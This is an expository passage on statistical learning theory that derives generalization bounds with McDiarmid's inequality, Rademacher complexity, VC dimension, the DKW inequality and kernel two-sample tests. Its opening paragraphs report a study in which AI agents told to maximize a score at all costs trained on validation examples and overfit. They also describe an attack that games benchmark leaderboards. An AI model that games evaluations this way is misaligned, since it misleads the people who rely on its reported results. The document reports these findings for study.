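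AI agents can make far more attempts than a person can. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting on eight datasets when their agents had neutral instructions and saw only scores. When they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples.

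Sun, Zeng and colleagues (*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, 2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, all judged on the same evaluation set. Under the competing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on 50,000 separate examples. Their own method reveals only which change, if any, it accepted, and applies a union bound over all possible histories of decisions. It accepted no false improvements, and its final classifier was within 0.04 points of the best competitor's.

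Leaderboards that report many scores may be riskier than those that report one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that for a single score, or any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only like ln k to track the best of k adaptive submissions. When the number of criteria grows like ln k and users may weight them freely, the test set has to grow like sqrt(k). They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 random combinations of two existing models. When the leaderboard revealed scores for each task, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 88% to 100% of trials. When it revealed only new records in the overall score, the rate ranged from 1% to 76%. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

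A language model can also depend on the test set without anyone submitting it twice. Developers train these models on text collected from the web, which may include the test questions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* proposes training every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it can't restore the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs, because a model that has seen the test examples was not fixed before those examples were drawn.

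## The largest gap over a whole class of predictors

Training usually means searching a class of predictors for one that does well on the sample, so the predictor it returns depends on the sample. One way to handle this is to bound the generalization gaps of all the predictors in the class at once, which covers whichever one the search returns. The union bound does this for k predictors, but it is useless for an infinite class, and most classes used in practice are infinite. For example, a spam filter might multiply each of nine features of an email by an adjustable weight and compare the total with an adjustable threshold, which gives infinitely many possible predictors.

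Let f be the largest generalization gap in the class:

f = sup_h [risk(h) − emp(h)]

Here h runs over the class, emp(h) is the empirical risk of h, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The symbol sup means the supremum, which is the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. Every predictor h in the class has a risk of at most emp(h) + f, so an upper bound on f gives a bound on the risk of every predictor in the class.

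### One example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n

Suppose S′ is a sample S with one example replaced. For any single predictor h, the risk does not depend on the sample, and the empirical risk changes by at most 1/n. So the gap of h on S is at most its gap on S′ plus 1/n, which is at most f(S′) + 1/n, where f(S′) is the largest gap on S′. Since this holds for every h, f(S) ≤ f(S′) + 1/n. Exchanging S and S′ gives f(S′) ≤ f(S) + 1/n. These bounds hold even if a different predictor has the largest gap after the replacement.

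All the difference constants are therefore 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f ≤ E f + sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The margin is the one-sided margin for a single predictor fixed in advance. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is 0.012, for a class of two predictors as well as for a class of networks with a billion weights. Lugosi makes the same point about the variance, which is at most 1/(2n) whatever the class. The bound on the variance from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality is half that. (For an infinite class, f must also be regular enough to have an expected value at all, a condition that *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* spells out.)

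The size of the class matters only through E f, which can be as large as 1. Suppose no input repeats and the class contains every possible function. Then for each sample, some member is right on all n examples and wrong on every other input. Its gap is 1, so f is 1 on every sample and E f = 1. McDiarmid's inequality still holds, but it gives no useful bound on the gap, as with the memorizing predictor.

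### Bounding the mean by symmetrization

E f depends on the unknown distribution. An argument called symmetrization bounds it above by a quantity that we can estimate from the sample and some coin flips.

Imagine a second sample of n examples, independent of the first and from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it, since only the proof uses it. Write emp′(h) for the average loss of h on it. The expected value of emp′(h) is risk(h), so

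E f = E sup_h E′[emp′(h) − emp(h)] ≤ E sup_h [emp′(h) − emp(h)]

where E′ averages over the second sample only. The inequality holds because choosing h after seeing the second sample gives at least as large a difference as choosing one h for all second samples.

Let ℓ_h(z) be the loss of h on example z. The difference emp′(h) − emp(h) is the average of n terms ℓ_h(Z_i′) − ℓ_h(Z_i). Since Z_i and Z_i′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no probabilities, but it reverses the sign of term i. We can do this at any set of positions, so we can also let coin flips choose the positions. If σ_1, …, σ_n are independent and each is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, then

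E sup_h [emp′(h) − emp(h)] = E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i [ℓ_h(Z_i′) − ℓ_h(Z_i)]

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can split the right-hand side into one part for each sample. The signs −σ_i behave exactly like σ_i, so both parts have the same expected value. This gives

E f ≤ 2 Rad, where Rad = E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_h(Z_i)

Rad, the Rademacher complexity of the class, measures how well, on average, the best member of the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample, with large losses at the pluses and small ones at the minuses. A single fixed predictor has complexity 0 because the signs average to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of 0 and 1 losses on the sample can put a loss of 1 at each plus and 0 at each minus. The signed sum of the losses is then the number of pluses, which averages half the sample size, so Rad is 1/2 and the bound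 on E f is 1.

When there are two possible labels and the loss is zero-one, the complexity has a more concrete meaning. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves Rad unchanged, again because the signs average to zero. So

2 Rad = E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i (2ℓ_h(Z_i) − 1)

and each factor 2ℓ − 1 is now +1 or −1. Matching it to σ_i amounts to giving example i a random label. If the best predictor for a random labelling gets a fraction e of the labels wrong, the sum divided by n is 1 − 2e. So 2 Rad is 1 minus twice the lowest error rate that the class can reach on random labels, averaged over labellings. If the best predictors still get 45% of random labels wrong, 2 Rad is 0.1.

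### Measuring the complexity on the sample

Rad still averages over samples that we don't have. Let Rad_S be the same quantity with the sample held fixed and only the signs random, which we can compute, at least in principle. Replacing one example changes one loss by at most 1, so it changes the supremum by at most 1/n for every choice of signs. Rad_S is the average of these suprema over the signs, so it also changes by at most 1/n. Its expected value is Rad, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that Rad_S falls below Rad by more than a given amount.

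Give each of the two applications a failure probability of δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class then satisfies

risk(h) ≤ emp(h) + 2 Rad_S + 3 sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

One of the three margins comes from f, and the other two come from Rad, because the bound uses Rad twice. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the three margins add up to 0.041.

Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to f − 2 Rad_S, gives a slightly better bound. This function has difference constants of at most 3/n, and its expected value is at most 0 by symmetrization. The inequality then gives the same bound with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which reduces 0.041 to 0.037.

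Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use a different convention. They put the factor 2 inside the definition of complexity and take the absolute value of the sum, so their theorems contain the complexity without a 2 in front. Their general theorem has the form

risk ≤ average cost on the sample + complexity + sqrt(8 ln(2/δ) / n)

The last term is 0.054 for 10,000 examples, more than four times the 0.012 above, although this theorem also uses the expected complexity. Its constant is larger because the theorem is more general. It lets the average on the sample use any function that is never below the loss, such as a smoother one that is easier to minimize. The proof first subtracts this function's value at a constant prediction. The resulting differences lie between −1 and 1, which raises the difference constants to 2/n, and the subtracted part needs a separate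 application of McDiarmid's inequality.

In an appendix, Bartlett and Mendelson treat the zero-one loss with two labels separately, using the 1/n argument. Their penalty is half their complexity plus sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). In the notation used here, the first term is at most 2 Rad when the class contains the opposite of each of its predictors, and the second term is the 0.012.

One set of random signs is enough to estimate the complexity, again by McDiarmid's inequality. For 10,000 examples with two labels, labelling them once by coin flips estimates 2 Rad to within 0.027 with probability 95%. So we could estimate the complexity of a class by replacing the labels with coin flips, training once and recording the error rate.

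The weak point of this recipe is that it requires the lowest error rate in the class, which Bartlett and Mendelson note is hard to find for the classes people care about. A search that stops at 45% errors when the class could reach 40% gives 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a bound that uses 0.1 is not a valid guarantee. Much of their paper therefore derives upper limits on the complexity of decision trees, neural networks and other classes from the complexity of their simpler parts.

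### A class of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension 10

An older measure of a class, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, needs no training run. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of assigning two labels to the inputs in it, some member of the class produces that assignment. Predictors that label points on a line "yes" up to some cut-off and "no" beyond it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the smaller of two points "no" and the larger "yes". The spam filter with nine weights and a threshold has VC dimension 10.

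The VC dimension limits how many different ways the class can label the sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d different labellings of n inputs when n ≥ d. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 2 × 10³⁴, far below the 2^10,000 possible labellings.

We can't simply apply the union bound to these labellings, because the sample determines which ones they are. Symmetrization removes this obstacle. Once the sample is fixed, so are the N labellings, and only the signs are random. For each labelling, let W be the average of the n products σ_i (2ℓ_i − 1). Each product is ±1 with equal probability, so by Hoeffding's lemma the expected value of exp(λW) is at most exp(λ²/(2n)). The exponential of the largest W is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so its expected value is at most N exp(λ²/(2n)). The exponential of the expected maximum is no larger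 than that, because the exponential curve bends upwards. Taking logarithms gives

2 Rad_S ≤ ln N / λ + λ/(2n)

and the best choice, λ = sqrt(2n ln N), turns the right-hand side into sqrt(2 ln N / n). With Sauer's limit on N,

2 Rad_S ≤ sqrt(2d ln(en/d) / n)

For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.126. The limit holds for every sample, so it also holds for Rad, without a second application of McDiarmid's inequality. At δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is 0.126 + 0.012 = 0.138, so a filter that gets 8% of its 10,000 training emails wrong has a risk of at most 21.8%. Reducing the complexity term alone to 0.01 would take about 2.7 million emails.

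The 0.138 can be much larger than the actual gap, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, all equally likely, the labels are fair coin flips, and the class contains all 1,024 ways of labelling the inputs, so its VC dimension is 10. Every predictor has a risk of 1/2, and the one with the lowest empirical risk gives each input the label it had more often in the sample. Each input appears about 1,000 times, and its two label counts differ by about 25 on average. This makes E f about 0.0126, a tenth of the complexity term.

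The factor of ten has two sources. Symmetrization doubles the mean in this example, since 2 Rad is 0.025. Sauer's lemma and the maximum over labellings add another factor of five, mainly because they allow for 10³⁴ labellings when the class has only 1,024. Measuring the complexity on the sample would avoid the factor of five and give a bound on the gap of about 0.06, including the larger McDiarmid term.

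McDiarmid's term is loose too, but it costs far less. The 95% point of f in this example is about 0.018, or 0.005 above its mean, where McDiarmid's inequality allows 0.012. (Bounds for suprema that use the variance of the losses can narrow this margin.)

Bartlett and Mendelson state a version of the VC bound without the logarithm, in which the complexity term is a constant times sqrt(d/n). Here sqrt(d/n) is 0.032. They don't specify the constant, so the theorem gives the right rate but no numerical bound for a particular sample.

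### Networks that can fit random labels

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) starts from a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that a network with more parameters than training examples can memorize arbitrary labels, although the same training procedure usually generalizes well on real data. If the lowest error rate on random labels is 0, then 2 Rad is 1, and the bound on the risk is above 1 whatever the empirical risk. Such a bound is called vacuous. McDiarmid's term is still only about 0.012 for 10,000 examples, so a sharper concentration inequality would not help. The bound is large because the class contains predictors with enormous gaps.

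One remedy is to make the class smaller by limiting the size of the weights. For linear scoring functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most r, Bartlett and Mendelson show that the complexity is at most Br/√n, however many weights there are. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks. But Litman and Guo report that bounds based on weight norms are also vacuous at practical scale. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly reports that uniform bounds worked well for linear classifiers, support vector machines and shallow networks but become extremely loose for modern deep ones.

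Nagarajan and Kolter raised a more basic objection in 2019. They considered the class of predictors that training actually produces on typical samples, which is the smallest class that still covers the outcome. They constructed cases in which every predictor in this class has a small risk, yet for each sample the class contains one that misclassifies every example in that sample. The largest absolute gap over the class is then close to 1, even though the trained predictor's gap is small. In those cases, bounding the largest gap cannot show that the trained predictor's gap is small, however well one estimates the complexity of the class.

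Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain large networks, but denies that the theory of generalization needs rewriting. Wilson's main tool is a union bound with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h in a countable class a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to h with failure probability δP(h). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

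risk(h) ≤ emp(h) + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The penalty now depends on the predictor that training returned, not on the worst one in the class. If P(h) is 2 to the power −C, where C is the number of bits in a suitable compressed description of h, then ln(1/P(h)) is C ln 2. So the penalty is below 1 only if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. A network that has memorized coin-flip labels needs about one bit per example for the labels alone, so its penalty is at least 0.59, which is consistent with its true risk of 1/2. A network with the same number of weights that compresses to a tenth of a bit per example has a penalty of about 0.19.

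Wilson reports that bounds of this family are non-vacuous even for models with billions of parameters, and attributes good generalization to a preference for simple solutions within a flexible class. The bounds are valid, since they again follow from the union bound. But the inequality holds for any method of choosing h, so it can't explain why training finds compressible predictors.

The guarantees for language models are still weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters with the number of active features in a dictionary of roughly 16,000 to 25,000. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the measured loss is 7.37 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound on the expected loss is 14.84 bits, only slightly better than the 15.62 bits from guessing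 uniformly over the vocabulary. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous. The bound for Google's larger Gemma-2B is better, at 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing, but the measured loss is 6.43.

Litman and Guo follow one network through training instead of analyzing a class of predictors. They split the possible changes in its outputs on the training examples into directions in which training reduced the loss and directions in which it did not. They prove that error left over in the second group, including any noise, has no effect on any test prediction. In one experiment, the changes in the training outputs predicted the changes in the test outputs with a correlation of 0.991. This approach explains more about a particular run than a bound over a class can, but unlike the bound, it requires the whole path of training.

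### Thresholds on a line, where the exact answer is known

For one infinite class we can compare the bound with the truth. Suppose a courier records n delivery times and wants to know, for every t at once, what share of all deliveries take at most t minutes. The true share is F(t), the distribution function, and the share in the sample is F_n(t), the empirical distribution function. Each cut-off t acts as a predictor with a loss of 1 when the delivery takes at most t minutes and 0 otherwise, so its risk is F(t) and its empirical risk is F_n(t). Let f be the largest error in either direction:

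f = sup_t |F_n(t) − F(t)|

The difference constants are still 1/n, by the same argument as before.

This class is special because the distribution of f is the same for every continuous F. MIT's *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) proves it by replacing each observation x with F(x). The new observations are uniform between 0 and 1, and all the errors stay the same. If F has jumps, f tends to be smaller. For large n, Kolmogorov's limit law gives

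P(√n · f ≥ M) ≈ 2 Σ (−1)^(j−1) exp(−2j²M²), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

Boost's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution*, the documentation of a software library, lists the mean of this law, which makes E f about sqrt(π/2) · ln 2 / √n, or 0.869/√n. McDiarmid's margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.224/√n. Together they give the bound

f ≤ 2.09/√n

with probability at least 95%. It uses the exact mean, so symmetrization costs nothing here.

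The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds f without going through its mean. Its three authors proved in 1956 that P(√n · f > M) is at most C exp(−2M²) for some constant C that they did not determine. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that C = 2 works for every n, every F and every M. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, points to Kolmogorov's limit law as the reason why no smaller constant is possible. Setting 2 exp(−2M²) equal to 0.05 gives

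f ≤ 1.36/√n

This is also the true value for large n. *Some applications of first-passage ideas to finance* (2013) gives about 1.358 as the 95% point of the limit law. The first term of Kolmogorov's series is exactly Massart's bound, and the next term is less than one millionth at this point.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality solved for the margin, which is sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). This equals Hoeffding's two-sided margin for one predictor fixed in advance, so covering all cut-offs at once does not widen the margin. A margin of ±0.01 still takes 18,445 deliveries, whereas McDiarmid's inequality with the exact mean requires 43,790.

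The reason for the difference is clearest for errors in one direction only. Let f now be sup_t [F(t) − F_n(t)], which matches the definition of the largest gap. For large n its limit law is

P(f ≥ t) ≈ exp(−2nt²)

while McDiarmid's inequality gives

P(f ≥ E f + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The right-hand sides are identical. The exponent 2 is therefore correct, but McDiarmid's inequality measures t from the mean, while the true tail has the same form measured from zero. The bound is too large by exactly E f, which is 0.627/√n. For 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the routes to a one-sided bound compare as follows:

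| Route | Mean, or bound on it | Bound on the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 10,001 possible loss patterns | 0.0429 | 0.0552 |
| Compute the Rademacher complexity exactly and double it | 0.0160 | 0.0282 |
| Use the exact mean | 0.0063 | 0.0185 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, one-sided | not needed | 0.0122 |

The first three rows include McDiarmid's margin of 0.0122, and the last row is the true value for large n. To find the complexity in the second row, we sort the observations. Each cut-off then gives the sum of the signs of the first k observations, so the supremum is the highest point of an n-step random walk, which averages about sqrt(2n/π).

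Centring at the mean loosens McDiarmid's bound by a smaller proportion as δ shrinks. In the two-sided case, the bound is 54% above the true value at δ = 0.05 and about 30% above it at δ = one in a million. The relative error in the probability, however, grows with the size of the deviation. For a deviation of 3/√n, the true probability is about 3 in 100 million, while McDiarmid's inequality with the exact mean gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000.

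Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, shows how a proof can avoid the mean. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality reveals the observations one at a time. Reeve instead reveals the whole sample from right to left by lowering the cut-off. If m observations lie at or below one cut-off, the number at or below a lower one follows a binomial distribution with m trials. For a number λ ≥ 0, Reeve defines

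M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^(n F_n(t)) / (1 + λ)^n

which is a martingale as t falls and has expected value 1 at every cut-off. Doob's maximal inequality extends Markov's inequality to the highest value that such a sequence ever reaches, so the probability that M(t) reaches 1/δ at any cut-off is at most δ. One step covers all the cut-offs, and a suitable choice of λ turns the limit on M(t) into a limit on F_n(t) − F(t). The result removes a restriction in Massart's one-sided theorem, which held only when exp(−2M²) was at most 1/2, and so settles in full a conjecture that Birnbaum and McCarty made in 1958.

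Reeve's proof works because the cut-offs are ordered, so the observations below a lower cut-off are always among those below a higher one. The predictors in a general class have no such order, and the mean of f is usually unknown. The standard approach for such a class is still to combine McDiarmid's inequality with an upper bound on its complexity.

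## The average of a sample of vectors

When the inputs are vectors and f is the distance between their average and the true mean, a few lines of algebra are enough to bound E f. For a class of predictors, the bound took a separate argument and a measure of complexity.

A vector is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a program turns each email into a list of 1,000 numbers, positive or negative, and scales the list to length 1. A spam filter could then compare a new email with the average vector of known spam, so it matters how close that average is to the mean of the distribution. In general, let X_1, …, X_n be independent draws from one distribution of vectors whose length is at most B. Write μ for the mean of the distribution, X̄ for the sample average and ‖v‖ for the length of v. Then

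f = ‖X̄ − μ‖

The length of a vector is its largest component in any direction, so f is the largest error of the sample average in any direction. Thus f is again the largest gap over an infinite class.

### A bound without the dimension

Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart. Replacing one input therefore moves X̄ by at most 2B/n, and its distance from μ can't change by more than X̄ moves. So c_i = 2B/n, the squares add up to 4B²/n, and McDiarmid's inequality becomes

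P(f ≥ E f + t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2B²))

To bound E f, write f² as a double sum of inner products:

f² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (X_i − μ)·(X_j − μ)

When i and j differ, the two factors are independent and have mean zero, so the expected value of their product is zero. Only the n terms with i = j remain, and

E f² = (E‖X_1‖² − ‖μ‖²) / n ≤ B²/n

The mean of a random number is never larger than the square root of its mean square, so E f ≤ B/√n. Setting the tail bound equal to δ gives t = B sqrt(2 ln(1/δ) / n). With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

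f ≤ (B/√n)(1 + sqrt(2 ln(1/δ)))

At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 3.45B/√n. For 10,000 emails it is 0.034, whether each email's vector has 1,000 coordinates or a million. The derivation uses only lengths and inner products, so it also holds in a Hilbert space, where vectors may have infinitely many coordinates but lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry.

The constant 3.45 is somewhat large. If each vector is +B or −B on a line with equal probability, the 95th percentile of f is about 1.96B/√n. If the vectors all have length B and spread evenly over a very large number of directions, f is almost always close to B/√n, so the bound on E f is nearly exact and almost none of McDiarmid's margin is needed.

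### One coordinate at a time

We could instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the d coordinates and combine the results with the union bound. Each coordinate lies between −B and B, so with probability at least 1 − δ every coordinate of X̄ is within B sqrt(2 ln(2d/δ) / n) of its mean. If all d errors are that large, the distance is √d times as long:

f ≤ B sqrt(2d ln(2d/δ) / n)

For the 10,000 emails this bound is 1.46, more than 40 times the earlier one and close to the greatest possible distance of 2. Reducing it to 0.034 would take about 18 million emails. Most of the increase comes from the factor √d, and little from the logarithm. The factor √d appears because the method allows every coordinate to be as large as B at once, although the squares of the coordinates of a vector of length B sum to only B².

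In two dimensions the loss is small. *Spectral approximation for the separable covariance mixture model* (2026) covers functions whose values are complex numbers, and its proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the real and imaginary parts separately. If replacing any one of N inputs changes the value by at most C, the result is

P(|f − E f| > t) ≤ 4 exp(−t² / (NC²))

For a real-valued function the bound is 2 exp(−2t² / (NC²)). Adding a second coordinate doubles the factor in front and halves the exponent, which raises the 95% limit from 1.36C√N to 2.09C√N.

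### Turning observations into vectors

Dimension-free bounds matter most for methods that work in infinitely many dimensions, and kernel methods are the main example. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two observations are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)), is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by the width σ. Other kernels compare texts or graphs.

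If a kernel satisfies a condition called positive definiteness, there is a map φ that turns every observation x into a vector φ(x) in a Hilbert space, such that

k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y)

We can think of φ(x) as the list of similarities between x and every possible observation. We don't need to write the list out, because the calculations use only inner products, which the kernel gives. The length of φ(x) is the square root of k(x, x), so if the kernel never exceeds K, every vector has length at most √K.

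The kernel mean embedding of a distribution is a single point, the expected value of φ(x) when x comes from that distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the distance between their embeddings. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses the MMD to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution, for instance before merging measurements from two laboratories.

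The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, two distributions with the same mean and variance have the same embedding, even if one has much heavier tails. With a Gaussian kernel, different distributions have different embeddings, so the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal.

### The threshold for two samples

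Suppose we draw m observations from each of two distributions. The test statistic is the distance between the average vectors of the two samples. Its square is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. We conclude that the distributions differ when the statistic exceeds a threshold. If they are equal, we want the probability of concluding that they differ to be at most a chosen level α.

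McDiarmid's inequality applies with 2m inputs. Replacing one observation moves one of the averages by at most 2√K/m, so the squared difference constants sum to 8K/m. The margin at failure probability α is therefore sqrt(4K ln(1/α) / m).

If the distributions are equal, the statistic f is the length of the average of m independent differences φ(x_i) − φ(y_i), each with mean zero. As before, the cross terms vanish, and

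E f² = (2/m)(E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)) ≤ 2K/m

where x and x′ are independent draws from the common distribution. The last term can't be negative, because E k(x, x′) is the squared length of the mean embedding. So E f ≤ sqrt(2K/m), and adding the margin gives the threshold

sqrt(2K/m) (1 + sqrt(2 ln(1/α)))

For K = 1, α = 0.05 and 1,000 observations in each sample, the threshold is 0.154. The formula for the threshold holds for every distribution and every sample size.

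Gretton and colleagues assume that the kernel is never negative, which allows a lower threshold. Two vectors of length at most √K with a non-negative inner product are at most sqrt(2K) apart, not 2√K. This halves the sum of the squared difference constants and replaces sqrt(2 ln(1/α)) with sqrt(ln(1/α)), which lowers the threshold by about a fifth at α = 0.05.

It is better to apply the inequality to the distance than to its square. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) applies McDiarmid's inequality to an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, which one observation can change by up to 4K/m. For two samples of equal size this gives a threshold of 4K sqrt(ln(1/α) / m). Gretton and colleagues derive the same threshold from an inequality of Hoeffding's. With 1,000 observations in each sample it is 0.219, while squaring the distance threshold of 0.154 gives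 0.024. When the samples are close together, changing one observation changes the squared distance by much less than 4K/m, but the difference constant must also hold for samples that are far apart.

### How conservative the threshold is

The usual alternative is to estimate the threshold from the data. Pool the two samples, divide the pool at random into two new samples, compute the statistic and repeat many times. The value that only 5% of the random divisions exceed becomes the threshold. If the distributions are equal, the original division is just one more random division, so a test that uses such permutations has the right false alarm rate at any sample size. Gretton and colleagues used a bootstrap, a closely related form of resampling, and compared it with McDiarmid's threshold at α = 0.05 on pairs of samples that really did differ:

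| Data | Observations per sample | Dimension | Differences missed, McDiarmid | Differences missed, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings I | 4,000 | 63 | 38% | 0% |
| Brain recordings II | 1,000 | 100 | 99.7% | 3.3% |
| Gene activity, healthy and tumour tissue | 25 | 12,600 | 100% | 1% |
| Forest records, single attributes | 538 | 1 | 3.9% | 0% |
| Forest records, ten attributes together | 1,000 | 10 | 86.6% | 0% |
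| Protein records, single attributes | 377 | 1 | 20% | 17.2% |

When both samples came from the same distribution, the McDiarmid test produced no false alarms in these experiments, although its permitted false alarm rate was 5%. With 25 observations and K = 1, its threshold is 0.975, while the statistic can be at most 1.41 with a non-negative kernel.

Much of the excess in McDiarmid's threshold comes from ignoring the distribution of the data. Gretton and colleagues set the width of their Gaussian kernel to the median distance between observations, which gives two typical observations a similarity of about 0.6. The mean square of the statistic is then about 0.8/m, not 2/m. If the vectors also spread over many directions, the statistic hardly varies, and its true 95% point is close to 0.9/√m. McDiarmid's threshold is 4.9/√m, so a test that uses it would need about 30 times as many observations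 to reach the same cut-off.

Resampling adds computation because it repeats the calculation for every random division. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids this by using a statistic that follows a normal distribution in large samples. McDiarmid's threshold is still useful in proofs, where a formula is easier to work with than a simulated value. *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2018), for example, uses it to guarantee the false alarm rate.

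### Pinelis's inequality

The bounds so far treat the mean of the length and the deviation from that mean separately. Pinelis (2012), in *Optimum bounds for the distributions of martingales in Banach spaces*, bounds the length in one step. Let S_k be the sum of the first k random vectors in a sequence. Each vector has expected value zero given the earlier ones, and vector j has length at most b_j. In a Hilbert space,

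P(‖S_k‖ ≥ r for some k) ≤ 2 exp(−r² / (2Σb_j²))

This is the two-sided Azuma–Hoeffding bound with lengths in place of absolute values, and it again does not depend on the dimension. The proof bounds the expected value of cosh(λ‖S_k‖), where cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). It uses cosh because cosh(λ‖v‖) is smooth at v = 0, where exp(λ‖v‖) has a sharp point, and this smoothness makes its growth easy to control. Adding vector j multiplies the expected value by at most exp(λ²b_j²/2). The factor 2 appears in the bound because cosh(x) is more than half of exp(x). The rest of the proof is the Chernoff method.

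For the sample average, the vectors in the sum are (X_i − μ)/n. If μ = 0, their length is at most B/n, and Pinelis's inequality gives a 95% bound of 2.72B/√n, which is smaller than the 3.45B/√n from McDiarmid's inequality. But if μ is unknown, X_i − μ could be almost 2B long, and Pinelis's bound doubles to 5.43B/√n. Azuma's inequality has a weaker constant for the same reason. At δ = 0.05, Pinelis's inequality gives the better bound when the length of μ is less than about a quarter of B.

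Pinelis's theorem also covers other ways of measuring length. If we replace the squares in the definition with p-th powers and the square root with a p-th root, for some p ≥ 2, the exponent is divided by p − 1.

### Vector-valued functions that are not averages

Many quantities in learning theory are vectors that depend on the sample in a more complicated way than an average does, such as the weights of a trained predictor. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, extend McDiarmid's inequality to any function f from n independent inputs to a Hilbert space. If replacing one input moves the output by at most β, then with probability at least 1 − δ

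‖f − E f‖ ≤ β√n (1 + sqrt(ln(1/δ) / 2))

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the length ‖f − E f‖, because the original theorem covers only real-valued functions. The mean of this length can be bounded using the Doob martingale, whose steps are uncorrelated for vectors as well. For an average, β is 2B/n, and the formula gives 4.45B/√n at δ = 0.05. Calculating the mean directly gives a sharper bound, 3.45B/√n. For complex-valued functions, the formula gives 2.22C√N at the same δ, slightly worse than the 2.09C√N from treating the real and imaginary parts separately. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) replaces the bounded-differences condition with limits on moments, which allows heavy-tailed vectors.

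The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each weight of the predictor. Training often stops when the average gradient on the sample is close to zero, but the expected gradient on new data may still be large. If the weights were fixed before the sample was drawn, the bound for averages would limit the difference between these two gradients, with B as the greatest possible length of a gradient. But the trained weights depend on the sample, so replacing one example can change all n gradients, say by up to β each. McDiarmid's inequality then adds a term of order β√n to the bound.

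Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, work with bounds in which this term is only of order β ln n. They also replace B by the root mean square length of the gradients at the trained weights, which is usually much smaller after successful training. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, remove the factor ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 examples, compared with 100 for √n. Their constants don't depend on the dimension. They also prove matching lower bounds for the underlying inequality, so under its assumptions only the constant can still improve. However, as the failure probability δ shrinks, the new term grows like ln(1/δ), while McDiarmid's grows like the square root of ln(1/δ).

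## A predictor chosen from the same data: algorithmic stability

A bound over a whole class has to hold for every predictor in it, including those that training would never return. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point to problems with d adjustable weights in which this is costly. Some predictors that minimize the empirical risk there have gaps √d times as large as the one that stochastic gradient descent finds. (That is the usual training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch.)

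So let f be the generalization gap of a single predictor, the one that a given algorithm returns when we train it on the sample S:

f(S) = risk(S) − emp(S)

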